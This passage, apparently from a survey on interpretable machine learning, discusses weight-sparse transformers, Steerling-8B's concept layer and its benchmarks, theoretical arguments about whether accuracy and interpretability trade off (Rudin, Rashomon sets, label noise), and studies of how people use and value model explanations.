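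Retrieval accuracy suffers most, probably because a search often depends on one name or number, while questions written to separate clusters of texts tend to be about topic and style. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, is more accurate, reaching 43.2 on the same retrieval tests. It is also easier to check than thousands of questions, because its explanations are just the shared words.

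### Where the names come from, and the bill

With an SAE, the network's representation determines the features, and someone guesses their names later. The activation is whatever the SAE computes, so the likely error is in the name, as with the Italian places. With questions, the name comes first and has a definite meaning, and the likely error is in the answer. Wrong answers are easier for a user to catch than wrong names, because anyone can read a text and disagree that it belongs in a coursework folder, but checking the name of an SAE feature takes many examples. SpLiCE is in between, because its words are fixed but CLIP determines what they look like.

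The two methods also lose information differently. An SAE leaves a residual that researchers can measure and, if necessary, add back. A list of answers has no residual, so whatever the questions don't cover is lost unless researchers add more questions.

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Naming the concepts is an additional expense. For M-CBM, naming and labeling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly 45 dollars for its 278 bird concepts and 420 dollars for its 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

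Sun and colleagues estimated that answering 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with about $41 with their classifiers. For a search engine, that difference makes the classifiers the clear choice. But the larger sum is less than 3 cents per article, so a hospital or court with a thousand documents could have the language model answer every question about each one for about $28, without relying on an opaque embedding for the answers.

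## Language models trained to be interpretable

Sparse autoencoders and question-based embeddings rewrite a representation that a network has already learned. A developer can instead train a network to be interpretable from the start, either by limiting it to so few connections that people can trace them or by giving it a layer of named concepts.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Because spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections, training favors keeping each concept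 in one place.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest neurons and channels that can do the task with all others held at their average activation. The search learns an on-off switch for each part and minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for each part left on. The target loss is 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

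The circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing a circuit's few parts and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the network does rely on them. The circuit for closing strings works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is active for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
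2. At the end of the string, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit alone.

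They analyzed only three circuits by hand, though, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. In the circuits for harder tasks, many parts still mix several concepts.

### What sparsity costs

For a network of fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because each neuron then has fewer connections and there are more possible places to put them. Training on more text improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

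Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while even a modest modern language model has billions. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

They suggest using sparse models to explain dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model to pair with an already trained dense model, using learned maps to translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

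### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single short description of a weight can hold across all the text a model handles. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess about when the weight matters, for example near verbs of speech.

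To score a guess, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and that restoring it in those places undoes 0.008 of the increase. The recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else undoes the other 0.002, the inverse is 0.2, and

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}) = \min(0.8,\; 0.8) = 0.8.$$

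A weight passes if the best guess for it scores at least 0.75 and picks out no more than half of all positions. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average over ten new samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the guess | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
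| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models have the same architecture and training text, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence for the effect of sparsity. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, but under the strictest test at least 85% of their non-zero weights have no reliable description. A description that passes covers only when a weight matters, so someone still has to work out what the weight does in those cases.

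### Features outside the constraint

Gao and colleagues applied a sparsity constraint to nearly all the weights in their models. If a constraint covers only part of a network, features can remain unreadable in the rest. An earlier method used an activation function called the softmax linear unit (SoLU). Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim credit it with increasing the share of neurons that respond to a single concept, without making the language model worse.

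SoLU multiplies each activation by its softmax value, which is its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials. This turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so it favors concepts that have their own neuron. However, the pattern spread over four neurons is only scaled down, and if RMSNorm comes next, it restores the pattern to (1, 1, 1, 1). A network can therefore keep some concepts spread over several neurons at low strength, and anyone who inspects only strong activations will miss them.

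### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has about 8 billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before its output. As a diffusion language model, it fills a block of 64 blanks in any order, whereas most language models write one token after another. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it and mention smaller predecessors, such as Backpack language models, which give each word several readable "sense" vectors.

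An automated system first tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into 33,732 concepts such as "Mediterranean cuisine", and labeled the training text passage by passage. The finished model then processes text as follows:

1. The transformer computes a hidden state $h$ at each position.
2. The concept layer gives a score from 0 to 1 to each named concept and to each of 101,196 unnamed ones, which the model learns by itself. It keeps the 32 highest named scores and the 128 highest unnamed ones.
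3. Each concept has a learned direction. The layer multiplies the directions by their scores and adds them up, which gives a named part $\hat k$ and an unnamed part $\hat u$.
4. Whatever remains is the residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$.
5. The output layer receives the sum of all three parts.

The output layer is linear, so the score for a token $y$ with output weights $W_y$ splits exactly:

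$$\text{score}(y) = W_y^\top \hat k + W_y^\top \hat u + W_y^\top \varepsilon.$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, let $h$ = (3, 2) and let the output weights for "olive" be (2, 1). The concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has the direction (2, 0). An unnamed concept has the direction (0, 2) and a score of 0.5. The table shows what happens when the layer scores the named concept correctly and when it scores it badly.

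| Score for "Mediterranean cuisine" | Named part | Unnamed part | Residual | Total for "olive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 8 |

The prediction is the same in both rows because the residual supplies whatever the concepts miss. In normal use, the concept layer therefore divides up the prediction without restricting it. Barbiero, who gave the developers feedback on their report, translates the architecture into a diagram and 33 lines of code, in which one line subtracts the concepts from the hidden state and the next adds them back.

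### How much the concepts explain

Whether this division is meaningful depends on training. Madsen and colleagues trained the named scores on the passage labels and penalized overlap between the named and unnamed parts. They also randomly dropped some of the residual to make the model rely on it less. For much of the training, they gave the output layer the correct named concepts instead of the predicted ones.

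They tested some of these choices on smaller models with about 1.5 billion parameters. When they removed the residual entirely, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, fell from about 36% to 31% (guessing gives 25%), so they kept the residual. In another test, they phased out the correct concepts completely. The model's capability didn't change, but a language model's ratings of how well each concept's name matched the tokens it promotes fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. As with concept bottlenecks for images, the model could predict well even when its concepts were less meaningful.

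Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for the 8-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning. This is the combined absolute size of the named and unnamed contributions to a token's score, divided by the combined absolute size of the named, unnamed and residual contributions. Because the measure counts named and unnamed contributions together, it doesn't show what share of a prediction comes from the named ones. It can also be high when the two cancel. If the named part adds 10, the unnamed part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 2, the concept contribution is 0.91, even though the total equals the residual.

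The concept-prediction error of 0.002 is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. If each passage contained ten concepts, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0027. The rating of 3.77 on a five-point scale is more informative, since it suggests that the tokens a concept promotes usually have something to do with its name. Instruction tuning raised the rating to 3.81 but nearly doubled the measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

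### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the model performs within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times more data. The table gives accuracy in percent before instruction tuning. Its training compute figures come from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' summary of the technical report. MMLU tests knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the average covers seven benchmarks.

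| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

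The developers conclude that Steerling is within about 10% of these models on average and ahead of those with comparable compute. The claim about comparable compute holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not for LLaDA, which, like Steerling, is a diffusion model and scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute. After instruction tuning, LLaDA leads by 21 points on a different set of six tests. All the comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the best models of late 2026 are much further ahead.

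The models in the table also differ in training text and methods, so the table can't show how much of the gap the concept layer causes. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to hiding too many tokens late in training, which lowered its MMLU score, and to using training text with little mathematics or code. Further training on a better mixture of text partly corrected these weaknesses.

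They also ran a cleaner test at smaller sizes, comparing models that differ only in the concept layer. They describe the drop in accuracy as small and constant across model sizes. But the concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling, which handicaps the smallest concept models and makes the trends hard to compare. A small drop is also less surprising when the layer passes the hidden state on unchanged, and it doesn't show that a model could predict about as well from the named concepts alone.

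### Steering through the concepts

If the concepts are part of the computation, changing one should change the text. Madsen and colleagues tested this near the end of the main training run by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states. Steering this way brought out the chosen concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the text was worse. For about a third of the concepts, usually rarer ones, the concept's own score stayed near zero however strong the steering was. The model had never encountered such changes in training, so Madsen and colleagues added a training phase that rewarded it for responding to them correctly. Steering's score then rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept strength and text quality, about the same as prompting's score before the extra phase (1.16).

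An outside test, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), had worse results. It checked whether Steerling recognized medical emergencies from descriptions of patients. In the cases written by a physician, Steerling missed 85 emergencies and caught 47. The researchers then set the scores of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of emergency to zero, which corrected 17 of the misses but disrupted 25 of the correct detections. Doing the same with random concepts corrected 26 and disrupted 29, so the choice of concepts made no detectable difference.

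The concept library comes from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, so it may not contain the right concepts for this task, although Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical. They also steered Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, along a direction computed from its hidden states after training. This corrected 19 of 79 misses and disrupted only 4 of 65 correct detections.

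## Whether accuracy and interpretability must conflict

When data is limited, restricting training to a smaller set of models, such as interpretable ones, can produce a more accurate model. The argument that accuracy and interpretability must conflict is that the best interpretable model can never be more accurate than the best model overall, but training may not find the best model overall.

### When a restriction improves accuracy

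Dziugaite and colleagues analyze the simplest kind of training, which picks the model $\hat h$ with the fewest errors on $m$ training examples. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of allowed models, the risk of $\hat h$ splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

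The estimation error depends on how far a model's error rate on the training examples can be from its true risk. Let $g$ be the largest such difference over all models in the set. On the training examples, $\hat h$ has an error rate no higher than that of the model with the lowest true risk. Each of these two models has a training error rate within $g$ of its true risk, so the estimation error is at most $2g$. Removing models from the set never increases $g$, because $g$ is a maximum over the set.

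With high probability, $g$ is at most of order $\sqrt{C/m}$. Here $C$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way. Linear rules with two inputs have a VC dimension of 3 because they can label some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. The lamp with two switches is one of the labelings they cannot produce.

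In the earlier invented example, the best unrestricted model errs on 5% of cases and the best readable one on 8%. To see how the amount of data matters, suppose the estimation error is $3/\sqrt m$ for the unrestricted set and $0.5/\sqrt m$ for the readable one.

| Training examples | Unrestricted model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 + 6 = 11% | 8 + 1 = 9% |
| 10,000 | 5 + 3 = 8% | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5% |
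| 250,000 | 5 + 0.6 = 5.6% | 8 + 0.1 = 8.1% |

The readable model is more accurate with fewer than about 7,000 examples and less accurate with more. Two research teams could therefore compare the same two kinds of model on different amounts of data and correctly reach opposite conclusions about which is more accurate.

The bound describes the worst case, and a particular trained model can do much better. Even a large network may have a small estimation error, so restricting it may not reduce that error much.

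A restriction also helps less when a complex model can do the task almost perfectly, because estimation error can then fall in proportion to $C/m$ instead of $\sqrt{C/m}$. In the example, $3/\sqrt m = \sqrt{9/m}$, so $C$ is 9 for the unrestricted set, ignoring constants. Suppose the best unrestricted model now makes no errors and the best readable model errs on 3% of cases. With 2,500 examples, the slower $\sqrt{C/m}$ rate would give an error of 6% for the unrestricted model and 4% for the readable one. At the faster rate, the unrestricted model's error is only 9/2,500, or about 0.4%. The faster rate isn't guaranteed for the readable set, because even its best model makes mistakes.

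Requiring readability can also make training harder without changing the best possible accuracy. One example is learning rules such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", which have three parts with any number of conditions in each. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a classical result that no efficient algorithm can always learn such a rule and state it in three parts, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Multiplying out the rule turns it into a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F". An algorithm can learn such lists efficiently, though it may need many more examples. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are $(2 \times 20)^3 = 64{,}000$ possible entries, so the learned list may be accurate but far too long to read.

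The analysis assumes that someone can decide which models are interpretable without looking at the training examples. It therefore doesn't directly cover sparse autoencoders, where people judge the features after training.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns tables whose columns already have a natural meaning. Rudin writes that on such data, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Rudin also criticizes a chart from DARPA, the US defense research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but plots no data and has no units on its axes.

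Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20,
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses,
3. anyone with more than three prior offenses.

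On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models have similar rates of both kinds of error. CORELS finds the list of rules $f$ that minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best rule list is computationally hard in general, but it took CORELS less than a minute on this dataset.

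The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about deep networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted many kinds of reoffending about equally well.

Rudin gives two further examples. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, the organizers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an interpretable additive model predicted just as well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Interpretable models let the team find errors in the data and revise their assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark can't measure this benefit if its dataset is fixed.

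Simple models can also be more reliable in use when they need fewer typed entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the mistakes are independent, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

Rudin and collaborators put a lot of work into the interpretable models in these examples. Rudin acknowledges that such models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, and that many organizations don't have analysts who can build them.

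### Many good models

Why should an accurate simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer uses the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. In machine learning, it means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

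$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\},$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest loss and $\theta$ is the difference one is willing to ignore. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in $\mathcal{F}$ that belong to this set.

If the simple models were a random sample of all models, a large ratio would almost guarantee a good one among them. Suppose 1% of 100,000 models are nearly as good as the best. A random sample of 526 would then give a 99% guarantee that the best simple model performs well. The sample would need only 104 models if 5% were good, but 5,156 if only 0.1% were.

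In practice, simple models aren't a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. Having many good models doesn't help if they all depend on the same interaction. If the lamp and its two switches were in a building with 100 other switches that don't affect it, a model could use the product $x_1x_2$ and give each of the other switches any tiny weight without making a mistake. There are infinitely many such models, but no linear rule gets more than three quarters of the cases right.

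The main theorem therefore needs two other conditions. When the predictions change, the loss must change by at most $K$ times the distance between the two models. Every good complex model must also have a simple model within a distance $\delta$. Together, these conditions imply that some simple model has a loss at most $K\delta$ above the best, regardless of the size of the Rashomon set. If the set is large, there are many such simple models, which gives people more choice and makes one easier to find.

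Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several different algorithms perform similarly on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. They also measured Rashomon ratios on 52 public datasets. As they allowed more complex models, the training error fell and then leveled off, while the share of good models shrank. The level of complexity at which the error leveled off was often a good choice.

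### Why noisy labels favor simple models

Labels are noisy when the input doesn't fully determine them. Two people with identical records can differ in whether they fall ill next year. Suppose each label flips with probability $\rho$. A model that erred on a share $R$ of the original labels then errs on

$$R_\rho = R + \rho\,(1 - 2R)$$

of the noisy ones, so the difference between any two models shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\rho$. With 20% of labels flipped, models that erred on 5% and 8% of cases err on 23.0% and 24.8%. Their 3-point gap is now 1.8 points.

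Noise also makes the training data less informative. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this leads analysts to simpler models:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. For the first model in the example, the variance rises from 0.048 to 0.177.
2. A higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. The main term in their bound grows with the square root of the variance, so here it almost doubles.
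3. Analysts notice the difference when they test on held-out data, and they switch to simpler models.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share are about as good as the best one, so an even simpler model may also do well.

Adding label noise to four real datasets reduced the best depth for a decision tree, as predicted. On 19 datasets, simpler sets of models had larger Rashomon ratios.

If the noise comes from truly unpredictable outcomes, nobody can recover the lost 1.2 points. But if it comes from mistakes in the labels, the first model is still 3 points better at predicting the truth, even though the test doesn't show it.

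By this argument, noisy problems such as predicting ozone levels shouldn't show a trade-off, yet Breiman reported one in 2001. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes this to Breiman's narrow idea of simplicity. Breiman seems to have counted only linear models and trees from the 1984 CART algorithm as simple. CART chooses one split at a time without optimizing the whole tree. Rudin also counts additive models and optimized trees as simple, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

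### Evidence from tables

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 described earlier mostly fit this account, which predicts that simple models fall furthest behind where the labels are most predictable. Simple models did about as well as complex ones where even the best model did poorly. On the COMPAS data, for example, no model was right more than 68.4% of the time, and the additive model beat XGBoost. Logistic regression was almost as good as XGBoost on a dataset where XGBoost did only moderately well, but far worse on two where XGBoost was nearly perfect. These are too few datasets to prove a rule.

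Whether a table shows a trade-off also depends on what counts as simple, because a model can be simple in Rudin's sense and still be hard to read. On hourly bike rentals, adding terms for pairs of inputs to additive models closed most of their accuracy gap with XGBoost, but people who saw those terms as heatmaps got most questions about the model wrong.

The most direct evidence about readable features comes from the child-welfare model, which lost almost no performance when the team retrained it on only those features. The restriction came from work with real users, but Zytek gave Zewe no figures for the change in performance. The county's model was also already linear, so the result doesn't compare readable features with a deep network's encoding. And some of its 461 features overlapped, so removing a few was unlikely to lose much information.

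### From tables to photographs and text

Rudin doesn't claim that the noise argument works as well for photographs. If a picture contains a chair, the label "chair" is always right, so a complex model can become nearly perfect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. This is also the case where an unrestricted model can benefit from the fast rate.

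Most of the noise in the bird data is in the concept labels. Each picture has one correct species, but its concept labels don't always match what it shows. This noise makes a readable encoder harder to train but doesn't affect an ordinary network, which never uses concept labels.

Rudin also describes language problems as non-noisy. That seems wrong for predicting the next word, since most sentences can continue in several ways. But noise favors simple models mainly when data is limited, because the main term in the 2023 bound shrinks as the square root of the number of examples grows. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. With that much text, the unpredictability of the next word is a much weaker reason to use a simple model.

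The condition that every good model has a simple one nearby is also much harder to meet for pixels. Semenova and colleagues cite a result for models that divide the input space into $N$ fixed regions and make one prediction in each. With $d$ inputs, these models can approximate a smooth function with an error at most proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If the constant is 1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 100 regions for two inputs, 10 billion for ten, and $10^{10{,}000}$ for the 10,000 pixels of a small picture.

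A concept bottleneck avoids this problem by computing named concepts first. A simple label predictor can then match a good complex model only if the concepts contain the information needed to predict the label. The concepts used for the knee X-rays met this condition, and the bottleneck lost no accuracy.

An encoder that predicts the label from concepts must also learn those concepts, which can be harder to learn than the label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers to recognize concepts from an image network's representation. They scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts in scenes and 37.5% for the scenes themselves. For example, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to recognize than "bathroom". For bird pictures,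 the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

Deep networks do have many equally accurate versions in another sense, because rotating a latent representation needn't change the predictions. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for this by treating $\mathcal{H}$ as a set of representations, so one version of a classifier can count as interpretable while another doesn't. If directions in a network's latent space match named concepts, an interpretable version can exist with no loss of accuracy, even without label noise. But training for accuracy alone doesn't favor that version, and rotation can't add a concept that the network never computed.

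The Rashomon argument also doesn't apply to rewriting a particular model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* points out that approximating a fixed function with a simpler one usually involves a trade-off. Sparse autoencoders and question-based embeddings are in this position because they start from an existing representation. A developer who trains a readable model from scratch can look for a different function that predicts equally well. The weight-sparse language models were trained this way, but they needed far more computation than dense models of similar ability.

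Rudin's example for images is the prototype network, which compares parts of pictures and was about as accurate as the networks it was built on. But Hoffmann and colleagues later found that its comparisons can rely on image-compression traces that people don't see, so similar accuracy doesn't show whether the explanation is readable.

### What people can do with concepts

*Disciplining Deliberation* notes that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. How much accuracy is worth giving up for interpretability depends on what readable features help people do.

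Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw ten pictures of scenes, marked which concepts from a list were present in each picture, and guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted. The explanations gave each scene a score calculated from the concepts the person had marked. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene was the model's prediction or, for the examples, how often people guessed the prediction.

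| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts that people found | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not asked | 60.0% |

Concepts barely helped more than examples and took longer. With about 30 people per group and standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

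The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. But 32 isn't a sharp threshold. People found a smaller share of the concepts with 16 than with 8, and they identified the model's prediction about equally well with 8, 16 or 32. Still, the usual bird vocabulary has 112 concepts, far more than most participants wanted to read.

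*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concepts help people make better decisions. In the study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of support, and each person judged ten items. The concept bottleneck model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and was right on eight of the ten items.

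| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. For the sparrows, only the two versions with concepts significantly improved accuracy over no support, but neither was significantly better than the label alone.

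The concepts seem to help most when the model is wrong. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. A readable encoding should be useful in these cases because a person can notice that a concept doesn't match the email.

People mostly changed concepts for good reason. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. They were more accurate on the pictures where they changed something (88%) than on the others (79%). With the emails, where concepts such as "problem alert" are more subjective, changing them made no difference.

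About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the sparrows rises to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). The people who remain may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for the emails, but motivation might matter more in an unfamiliar task.

The conditions were favorable because there were only six concepts, and the researchers checked that all of them were visible in the sparrow pictures. Everyone with support saw predictions from the same model, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better with a more accurate black box. Across all participants, seeing concepts raised people's accuracy by 2 to 4 points over seeing the label alone. Requiring concepts lowered the accuracy of Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The tasks are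 too different to subtract one number from the other, but on a task like this, the benefit of seeing concepts could be smaller than the accuracy lost by requiring them.

### What people prefer when they have to choose

Surveys measure what people want from systems that make decisions about them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated how important it is that an AI system can explain its decisions in non-technical terms, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Ratings averaged 3.70 and 3.68 in representative samples from the two countries. Explanations mattered more when the stakes were high or when the system allocated something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

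In another study, 261 people rated the importance of explanations for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose and stayed at 3.72 or above.

The answers changed when people had to choose between accuracy and explainability. 1,344 Americans used a slider that ran from a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one with the opposite properties. On average, they favored accuracy, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. High stakes and scarcity increased this preference, but the effects were extremely small.

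The slider's ends are unrealistic, since nobody would use a system that is "not at all accurate". The instructions also described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues say may have made accuracy more attractive. People who stay near the middle of the scale seem to want some accuracy and some interpretability. The survey doesn't show how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

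Preferences may also depend on the kind of decision and on having time to think. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. They compared three systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in two healthcare scenarios and two others. For healthcare, the jurors favored accuracy. In the other scenarios, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because explanations give people a chance to learn and improve their prospects. For example, someone who learns why an employer rejected their application can address the problem before applying for another job. Thirty-six jurors are too few to give reliable percentages for the public.
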